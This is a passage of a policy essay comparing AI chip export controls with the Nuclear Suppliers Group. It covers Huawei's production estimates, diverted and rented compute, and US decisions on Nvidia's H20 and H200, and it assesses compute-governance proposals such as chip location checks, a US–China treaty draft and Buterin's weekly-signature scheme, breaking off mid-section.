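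High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to delivering more chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use old stocks of Samsung memory or memory diverted in 2025, and that another 80,000 use newly diverted memory. About a third of Huawei's nominally domestic output that year thus depends on foreign memory. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms.

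In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is strong evidence that the restrictions work. The most important one here is the American control on memory from Korean factories.

Epoch AI's forecast relies partly on Huawei's own figures. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a model called the 950PR, and Epoch AI takes that number from Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. A shortfall would lower the total but not change the general picture.

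The evidence is firmer for some of what China has already built. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that an operating data centre in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a larger site in the same region with at least 160,000 of Huawei's best chips, the 950DT, according to TechNode (2026). That would take at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models and currently has no plan to train on them.

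UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a far more ambitious industry goal for 2030 of more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month, up from about 30,000 in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that the real problem was a shortage of production capacity, which he expected to ease in about five years. Epoch AI puts Huawei's best chip about four years behind. Its estimate deserves more weight, because Liang's company works closely with Huawei and he was seeking money from the investors he was addressing.

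Lithography explains much of the gap. SMIC has to rely on DUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect it to get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. By late 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype that could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Analysts cited by UDN think matching today's EUV machines would take China at least ten years and perhaps as many as fifty. Huawei's alternative is to stack layers of logic, but the first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's.

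These estimates help show how long governments can use the supply chain to control AI. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which concentrated chip production makes such control workable is getting shorter. Dassen of ASML gave a related warning that bans speed up Chinese competitors. Both may be right about the direction, but by Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese factories will not end the concentration before 2030.

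### Diverted chips and rented compute

Chinese companies use chips obtained in breach of American export controls, as well as chips made at home or bought legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate's 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range these chips would make up most of China's computing power.

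The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from public allegations of chips diverted from legitimate sales channels, which total almost 300,000 H100s. Adjusting for false claims and undetected cases raises this to a median of about 530,000. The second starts from reports on the resale market in China and gives about 700,000.

Both figures depend on guesses, especially about how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%. An analyst at ChinaTalk separately estimated 452,000 H100s, which is well within Epoch AI's range. But Epoch AI took part of its method from the earlier study that ChinaTalk built on, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

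China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale diversion, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

Much less is known about rented compute, which was generally legal before November 2026. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s from cloud providers. The upper figure, nearly half of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, is a ceiling and not a likely value. The post's main point is that cloud providers do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese companies, and its author knows of none that report it to the US government.

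Indirect evidence suggests that access abroad mattered. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. The newspaper also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The patterns alone cannot show whether a developer used diverted chips in China or rented chips abroad.

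The leaks are large compared with Chinese production, but they have not brought China close to the United States in AI computing power. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much as the United States in 2025, according to UDN. Epoch AI's national shares, 10% for China and 72% for the United States, imply nearly the same ratio. The supplier states have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they seem to have limited how many it has.

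### Washington's decisions on the H20 and H200

That limit also depends on what the US government allows companies to sell. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with the October 2023 rules, and Chinese customers bought nearly $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it lifted the restriction, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from its AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. China then restricted imports of the H20.

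In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the far more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed his summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Trump never granted Nvidia's request to also sell Blackwell chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report, describes the H200 decision as a sign of Huang's strong personal relationship with the president.

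BIS wrote the decision into its licensing policy in January 2026. The policy protected supplies for American customers and limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, so each H200 had to pass through the country on its way from Taiwan, and the government collected a 25% tariff there.

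Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the administration seems to have allowed the sales because it concluded that controlled access could slow China's efforts to replace American chips. In an opposing analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

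Neither the administration nor its critics got the result they predicted, because the Chinese government kept the chips out. It reportedly agreed in January to let in several hundred thousand. But by May, Nvidia had delivered none, and the ten Chinese companies with American licences had pulled back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

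Several large internet companies in China did later obtain about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026, a figure that includes other chips of the same generation. About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stored chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

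On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

Among the supplier states, Washington clearly set the rule. Taiwan's factories make the H200 and South Korea's make much of its memory, but neither government is known to have had a say in any of these decisions. Washington's permission did not guarantee sales, because the Chinese government could still refuse the chips.

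Beijing's refusal also suggests that it objects to depending on American chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country reliant on American technology. According to UDN, senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who rejected Chinese chips was a traitor.

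In Pettit's terms, Beijing was turning down a supply that another government could cut off at will. China could do that because it had Huawei's chips and rented compute as alternatives, but the decision still left its AI companies with less computing power.

### Does a second chokepoint disperse authority?

China's leverage supports the dispersal claim in one respect. The United States must now consider what Beijing might withhold before tightening its controls, and it has already delayed the Affiliates Rule. Some of that restraint may also help other countries. For instance, the delay benefited a blacklisted Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand and the subsidiary's Thai customers.

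This restraint is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China's rare-earth leverage may also fade as other countries build mines and refineries, which is part of Pax Silica's purpose. Beijing has a reason to use that leverage sparingly, because every threat encourages customers to invest in alternatives.

For an outside state, a second power with a veto is mostly another obstacle. Suppose India wants machines for an advanced chip factory and needs American, Dutch and Japanese approval. If each government refuses 10% of the time, independently, India gets the machines 73% of the time. If China's suspended rule came into force and Beijing refused equally often, that would fall to 66%. The United States and China could also set conditions that no buyer could meet at the same time, for example if Beijing penalised a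 company for obeying an American restriction.

A rival seller of AI chips would help outside states much more, because buyers refused by Washington could turn to Huawei. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. BIS also discouraged foreign customers in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export controls, because their production probably involved American technology. If Chinese output grows enough for large exports in the 2030s, countries such as Malaysia could begin to bargain with two suppliers.

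Until then, the evidence better supports the view that there are two centres of authority and that most states have no say in either. China's October rules applied to every country, but Beijing suspended them in a deal with Washington alone. European and Korean manufacturers kept their supply of magnets because the two presidents reached that deal, which European and Korean governments cannot extend.

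Brazil is one of the countries where advanced chips have needed an American licence since November 2026. If China's suspension lapses on 10 January 2027, a Brazilian motor maker could also need a permit from Beijing to sell its motors in Argentina.

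## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: an earlier club of exporters

Exporters of nuclear technology have coordinated their controls for half a century through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 member governments agree on conditions for selling nuclear material, equipment and know-how. Like Pax Silica, the group has no power to make binding rules. Yet a country that wants to import a reactor will face the group's conditions from almost every supplier, even if that country is not a member.

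### From India's test to the London meetings

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Both countries had supplied these for peaceful purposes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, already required exporters to put their nuclear sales under safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. But neither India nor France, which was a major exporter, had joined the treaty, so it did not bind them.

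The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how the US secretary of state brought the exporters together. His advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. Kissinger chose the small meeting, probably because a smaller group could agree more easily.

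France was reluctant to join because it feared that other countries would see it as part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without France, and France could sell whatever the others refused to sell. In April 1975 Kissinger therefore promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. Days later, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London.

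France soon used its veto to block Canada's proposal that exporters insist on "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only the goods sold. France objected that this would impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had not joined it, and the United States did not press the French. In the guidelines of November 1975, exporters agreed to require safeguards only on listed goods and to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can produce material for bombs.

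Buyers did not see the guidelines until February 1978, when the IAEA published them at the group's request. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department had been reluctant to publish them but wanted to calm developing countries' fears of a "secret cartel".

Members then stopped meeting, partly because they still disagreed about full-scope safeguards. They met again in 1991, after the Gulf War revealed that Iraq, an NPT member, had been buying ordinary industrial goods for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 they adopted a second set of guidelines for such dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales to states that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states.

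The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven governments to 48. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s, China in 2004, Mexico in 2012 and Serbia in 2013, and nobody has joined since, according to its membership list. Most members now import more of these goods than they could make, so the group is much broader than the handful of states that control chokepoints in chip supply.

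A country still needs the agreement of every existing member to join. Members consider, among other things, whether a candidate can supply listed goods or lies on a transit route for them, so a country that only buys would have a weak case. A newcomer must also accept the existing guidelines in full, under a 1993 procedure described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

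### How voluntary guidelines bind a buyer

The guidelines are not legally binding, but members promise to apply them through their own laws. Suppose Kenya wants to buy a power reactor from a South Korean company:

1. The company applies to its own government for an export licence. South Korean officials find the reactor on the group's list of nuclear goods.
2. Kenya must formally assure South Korea that it will not use the reactor for nuclear explosives. It must also protect the plant to IAEA standards and accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.
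3. Kenya must promise to pass the reactor on only to a country that gives the same assurances. For the most sensitive items, such as material usable in weapons, it would also need South Korea's consent.
4. If Kenya dislikes these terms, it can approach a French, Russian or Chinese company. Those governments are members too, so their officials should ask for the same assurances.

Each government decides for itself whether to sell, without a vote by the group. Kenya has to accept the conditions because the sellers, whose goods are interchangeable, have agreed not to compete by offering easier terms.

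If a member refuses a sale of dual-use goods, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving the same sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington, calls this the "no undercut" policy.

The guidelines have also spread to countries outside the group. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have effective export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) explains that many governments copied existing control lists, including the group's, to save the time and expense of writing their own. Text drafted by 48 governments has thus become law in countries that had no part in drafting it. A state can also formally declare that it follows the guidelines, but this gives it no rights in the group.

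Nobody in the group checks whether members follow the guidelines. Exporters may override the conditions if a reactor's safety depends on a delivery or if a supply agreement predates the 1992 rule. Between the late 1990s and 2007 Russia used both exceptions to supply India, and in 2004 China used the exception for earlier agreements to supply reactors to Pakistan. Reitmann reports that other members found the justifications weak, but the sales went ahead. A buyer could therefore get around the group if a large supplier was determined to sell to it, an option Kenya would probably lack.

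### The non-aligned states' complaint

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons gave up the option of building them. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and committed all parties to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. This gives buyers a stronger claim to nuclear technology than anyone has to AI chips, although the word "possible" leaves suppliers some discretion.

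Indonesia presented the buyers' case at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, on behalf of the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The group's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) complains of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including those imposed through export control regimes that exclude these countries. In a second statement that day, the group argued that any limit on transfers to a treaty member with comprehensive safeguards is inconsistent with the treaty.

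The complaint is fairly narrow, because the 1992 condition asked nothing new of NPT members without nuclear weapons, which already have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. It mainly affected countries outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel. The non-aligned states themselves want full safeguards to be a condition of trade with those countries.

They object to the conditions that suppliers added for countries inside the treaty. A buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must meet requirements such as having an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The NPT does not require one. Since 1994 members have also promised to approve a sale only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. A supplier can therefore refuse a buyer that meets all its treaty obligations.

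Enrichment is the hardest case because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Pandey (2026), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, describes an established norm of denying this technology to other states. Iran challenged the norm by claiming a right to enrich under the treaty. In Pandey's view, the 2015 nuclear deal normalised Iranian enrichment under IAEA safeguards. But a right to enrich does not oblige any country to sell centrifuges.

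### The suppliers' reply

The group describes its own work in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It concedes that outsiders "have not been part of the decision-making process" and says its members understand their concerns. Members insist that they are only meeting their obligations as suppliers and that common conditions make peaceful trade easier.

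The Nuclear Suppliers Group also argues that its guidelines do not discriminate, because members must give one another the same assurances that outsiders give. This is a good answer to the charge of double standards, but not to the complaint about participation, because an importing member such as Mexico can block a change to the guidelines and an importing outsider such as Indonesia cannot.

Suppliers also argue that they rarely refuse anyone, and that almost all refusals have involved countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Reitmann adds that two UN reviews in 2022 contained no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. In the same year, export controls of all kinds covered 2% of the European Union's exports and blocked 0.04%.

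These figures suggest that European governments refuse about one controlled export in fifty, but they are weak evidence about nuclear trade in particular. They also leave out sales that nobody proposed because they would obviously be refused, which is probably common with enrichment technology.

The best argument for the group is that NPT members later endorsed its most important condition. A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended full-scope safeguards, the group adopted them in 1992, and the treaty's 1995 conference supported them as a condition of new supply. Buyers had a say at that conference and could have objected. This is much closer to the ongoing consent that Buchanan and Keohane want than a comment period on a BIS rule is. But the 1995 endorsement did not cover every condition the suppliers have added.

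### The 2008 waiver for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh of India agreed to open civilian nuclear trade between their countries. India had nuclear weapons and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors, so it did not meet the group's 1992 condition. The United States asked the other members to waive the condition.

The group, which then had 45 members, met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008 and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon, and they wanted to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. Almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 changes, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

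A second meeting began on 4 September. Varadarajan (2008), relying on a senior Indian official, describes small committees drafting new wording, which the Americans then passed to India. The Indians accepted, changed or rejected it. India was not a member of the group, but it had more influence over the text than many members.

India refused to accept conditions on testing. Instead, its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated its voluntary promise not to test, and Austria called his statement decisive when it dropped its objections, according to Rediff. Meanwhile, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, was telephoning foreign governments to win their support.

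China was less open in its opposition. Its delegates said they needed more time to consult Beijing, but the arms control analyst Lewis (2008) wrote that China had apparently worked behind the scenes to block the waiver. Pacific Forum (2019) says that Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao before the last day's talks, which the Chinese delegation did not attend. After three hours the German chair announced a consensus.

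One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" greeted the decision to grant India a waiver and that many delegates felt the Americans had pressured them, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. In practice, consensus meant that no government was willing to block the waiver alone.

The final text refers to Mukherjee's commitments but does not end trade automatically if India conducts a nuclear test. New Zealand declared that it would expect a test to void the exemption. Members can call a meeting to discuss a test, but the Arms Control Association points out that any one of them could block a collective decision to cut India off. Before the waiver, any member could have used the same veto to keep India out of nuclear trade. Each government could still stop its own exports after a test.

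The waiver also shows how unequal the members' vetoes were. France sold nuclear technology that other suppliers could not control without its help, and it held out against full-scope safeguards for years. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand gave way within three days. They had little or no nuclear power industry, so they had little to bargain with except their votes, and the United States could penalize them for using those votes.

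The objectors did win some concessions. The waiver included a reminder to members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the group was already negotiating stricter criteria for such sales. When members agreed on these criteria in 2011, Indian media and opposition parties attacked them as a reversal of the waiver, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

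For countries outside the group, the waiver made the 1992 condition less legitimate. The treaty's members had endorsed the condition in 1995, but the 45 suppliers waived it for India, which had never joined the treaty. India gained access to foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, though other states had given up the right to build weapons in return for such access. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement was still demanding a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty without full safeguards.

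### India's bid for membership

The waiver left India following guidelines it could not vote on. According to Rediff, an earlier draft provided for India's "participation" in decisions about amendments, but the final version offers only "consultations". India applied to join the group in 2016 and needs the agreement of every member, including China, which has insisted that new members belong to the NPT.

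Supporters argue that including India would strengthen efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Opponents reply that India already follows the guidelines, that another member would make consensus harder, and that the group should not admit a nuclear-armed state that has refused to join the treaty. Reitmann also mentions criticism that India's civilian and military facilities are still not fully separated. Pakistan wants to join too, but it faces similar objections and has a worse record of spreading nuclear technology.

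India was still outside the group in the summer of 2026, when Australia repeated its support for Indian membership. ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026) reports that on the same day the two countries completed arrangements for long-term exports of Australian uranium. India can therefore buy much of what it needs without being a member, but it has no vote with which to block further restrictions like those of 2011 or keep Pakistan out.

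### How chip controls compare

| | Nuclear exports | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying treaty | The NPT, which nearly every state has joined | None |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA, an international agency | None; BIS relies on sellers' checks, reports and its own investigations |
| Prohibited use | Nuclear explosives | No single use; limits depend on the chip, the buyer and the purpose |
| Ordinary civilian use | Narrow for specialised nuclear goods, wider for dual-use goods | Very wide |

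The treaty gives buyers a promise they can hold suppliers to. Indonesia can accuse exporters of breaking Article IV at a conference where both sides have seats. Malaysia can tell BIS that the data-centre rule is unfair, but it has no American promise of access to chips in exchange for limits on its own conduct.

The IAEA lets a buyer prove its good faith to someone other than the seller. Suppliers and non-aligned states disagree about a great deal, but both accept its inspections. A Malaysian data centre buying AI chips, by contrast, has to satisfy an American supplier and, in some cases, American officials, whose country's cloud companies compete with it.

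Compliance is also easier to demonstrate when the prohibited use is defined. Inspectors can measure a country's plutonium and enriched uranium and check whether any is missing. Chips leave no comparable material to measure, and the same chips can train a translation system or a tool for attacking computer networks. The November 2026 rule mostly avoids this problem because it is based on where a data centre's customers are headquartered, so a Chinese customer's harmless work usually counts towards the threshold too.

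AI chips differ most from nuclear items in how widely civilians use them. Before adding a dual-use item to its list, the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether proliferators have sought it, how many suppliers there are, and how much people use it for other purposes. AI chips would be good candidates on the first two counts, since restricted buyers want them and few firms make them. But banks, hospitals and universities also use them, so equally strict controls would affect far more people who pose no danger.

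### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear suppliers formed a club because they could undercut one another. The United States had to persuade France to join, and the promise of decisions by consensus helped. With chips, the United States can often impose controls without making such a concession. The foreign direct product rule covers South Korean memory chips without Seoul's agreement, and the MATCH Act could extend American law to Dutch chipmaking machines. The United States had no such power over French reactors, and it would have to give that power up before every chip supplier could have a veto. The history of the nuclear group is therefore a poor basis for predicting that chip controls will develop into such a system.

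The nuclear group also included rivals. The Soviet Union was a founder and China joined later, and both had their own reasons to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. China, the main target of the chip controls, has no comparable reason to help enforce them. If it eventually exports AI chips in large numbers, the present suppliers will face the problem Kissinger had with France, but with a competitor they have spent years trying to hold back.

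Timing also makes the nuclear model harder to copy. Members took 17 years to get from their first guidelines to full-scope safeguards, but the delay mattered less because reactors run for decades. An AI chip can fall behind the frontier in two or three years, so a performance threshold could be out of date before 48 governments agreed on it.

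## Proposals to govern AI safety through chips: who would hold the controls?

Export rules mostly govern who may have AI chips. Some researchers want to use the chip supply chain to stop anyone, including companies in the supplier states, from building dangerously capable AI. Their proposals range from chips that report their location verifiably to a treaty that would let American and Chinese inspectors veto training runs in other member countries. Whether a proposal disperses authority depends on who writes its rules, who can change them and who can appeal.

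### Why chips looked governable in 2024

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in an influential early paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or dataset can pass it on, but a seller can withhold a chip. Regulators can also count chips and the operations they perform. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide.

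The fourth reason was the concentrated supply chain. The paper reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips have only one. It also estimates that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to them could work without affecting nearly all other computing.

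Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect, and they disagreed about which policies were desirable. The paper calls compute governance "a double-edged sword" that could prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. Companies might capture the regulator, and officials might use their control over compute to suppress dissent.

To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing, protecting privacy and reserving controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. They also wanted regulators to review every threshold at least once a year and to accept public comment, judicial review and internal inspectors. They described these procedures as domestic safeguards, which an American company could use against an American regulator but which would benefit a Malaysian company only if American law allowed it.

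From this point of view, conditions have mostly worsened since then. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed", but by the end of 2025 five American companies owned most of the world's AI compute. They had also praised President Biden's executive order for covering only training runs that would have cost at least $100 million in rented compute. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The American rule of November 2026 applies once a data centre's Chinese customers rent about 750 H100s.

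American export law also has weak procedural safeguards. BIS put the November rule into effect before considering comments. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, and his decision is final. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review of agency decisions.

### Location and usage checks

The simplest safeguard would have a chip prove roughly where it is. Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in his April 2026 review, describes a method based on the speed of light:

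1. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the round trip. A reply within five thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

A quick reply to a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in or near the Malaysian state of Johor. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves much less, since a chip in Johor might have a poor connection.

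Ansari thinks the software version could be achieved soon. He cites an estimate that the system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could sign the messages.

Location checks would help BIS find diverted chips, but they would not show who was using them. If a Chinese company rented chips in Johor, the chips would still pass. To catch that customer or an oversized training run, regulators would need a usage check, which is much harder to build. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

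Stronger designs would give each chip an allowance of computation that runs down as it works. The chip would need a new licence to continue, and in one version its speed would fall to 1% of normal if the licence expired. Ansari found no working prototype of tamper-resistant metering. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

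The main proposal in Congress for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before companies export them. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised location or that someone had tampered with it. The November 2026 rule still relies on suppliers' inquiries and reports instead of signals from the chips.

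Under that bill, Congress and the Commerce Department would write the rule and could change it. A foreign owner whose chip gave a suspicious reply would have to convince the seller or BIS that nothing was wrong. The bill concerns location, so it would not by itself let Washington turn off foreign chips, but it would create a channel that a later law could use for more than checking location.

Location checks could still help outside states. Sastry and colleagues point out that export controls target whole countries and companies partly because governments cannot see how buyers use their chips. If a Singaporean data centre could prove that its chips had never left, BIS would have less reason to treat Singapore as a diversion risk. The servers are also cheap enough for a group of Southeast Asian governments to run their own, which would give them independent evidence in a dispute, though BIS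 would have to accept it.

Ansari argues that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over their infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects reactors with their governments' consent and cannot shut them down remotely. In Pettit's terms, having the power to remotely disable another country's chips would be domination.

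### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Some researchers would go much further than tracking chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes such AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods.

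The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, with some exceptions. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the Biden administration's 2025 framework, and some models already exceeded it in 2025. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, the most allowed outside those facilities, would take about two years to reach the banned level.

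Suppose France joined the treaty and a French university wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations:

1. France would report the plan to the treaty's technical body and give its staff supervised access to the code and data.
2. American and Chinese inspectors would go to the data centre and check that the university was using only approved methods.
3. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes.
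4. The technical body could monitor the training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the United States or China could veto any exception.

An Executive Council would make policy, appoint the head of the technical body and be able to overrule that body. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and it would act by consensus. It could invite other governments to join its discussions without a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could act quickly and would reflect the two countries' actual power over AI.

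The council's powers would be especially unequal for surprise inspections of suspected sites, which would also need consensus. The United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Inner Mongolia, but France could not block one near Paris, though it would have some say over which inspectors carried it out.

Other countries might get seats later. The draft mentions states with "specific leverage over AI development", which would give the Netherlands a good case and Kenya almost none. It also proposes that Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, declare itself bound by the council's rules and accept inspections without becoming even an ordinary member, much as it does for nuclear materials.

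Countries that stayed out could not own or operate AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would use export controls to deny them these, and could use sanctions or stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to avoid such action when it is unnecessary. A government that joined mainly to keep its chip supply would be giving the sort of consent that Buchanan and Keohane call hardly voluntary.

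Scher and colleagues defend this coercion by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere. If they are right, no country can reasonably claim a right to ignore the danger, and binding Brazil could be justified. But the same danger gives everyone a stake in how the council acts, so under the all-affected principle it supports a wider council rather than rule by two governments.

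The treaty's proponents concede that it could create openings for authoritarian abuse, but they expect greater dangers without it. A private company might build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument for outside control of AI companies, but it does not show that the United States and China alone must hold that control. Compared with American export law, the treaty would also give China a veto, but most other countries would still have none.

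### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours technologies that spread power rather than ones that let a small elite decide for everyone (Buterin 2025, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his January 2025 post). He nevertheless proposed a way to shut down most of the world's AI computing.

Under Buterin's proposal, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that kept it running only if it received three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties, and any of them could stop the chips by withholding its signature. Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two in a crisis. He would leave consumer hardware alone and would turn to this plan only if making companies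 legally liable for harm proved too weak.

The same signatures would work on every chip in the world, so the three bodies could not turn off Brazil's chips while keeping American ones running, which a government using ordinary remote licences could do. Buterin's design would protect outside states against selective shutdowns even if they had no say in the decision. However, a supplier state could still refuse to let them buy the chips.

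The proposal does not specify how to choose the three bodies or how a data-centre owner could challenge a shutdown. The technology is not ready either; Ansari puts shared control of this kind in his least mature category and knows of no prototype. Designers would have to decide how to store the keys and what should happen if a signatory failed to respond.

Control also depends on who could change the lock. An H100 starts only with software signed by Nvidia. If Nvidia could sign an update that removed the weekly check, it would in effect hold a fourth key, and the US government might order the company to use it. Designers could prevent this by building the three bodies' keys permanently into the chip, but then replacing a body that became corrupt or ceased to exist would require replacing the chips.

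### How many keys, and whose?

The number of signatures a chip needs determines what each key holder can do. With three holders, the possibilities are:

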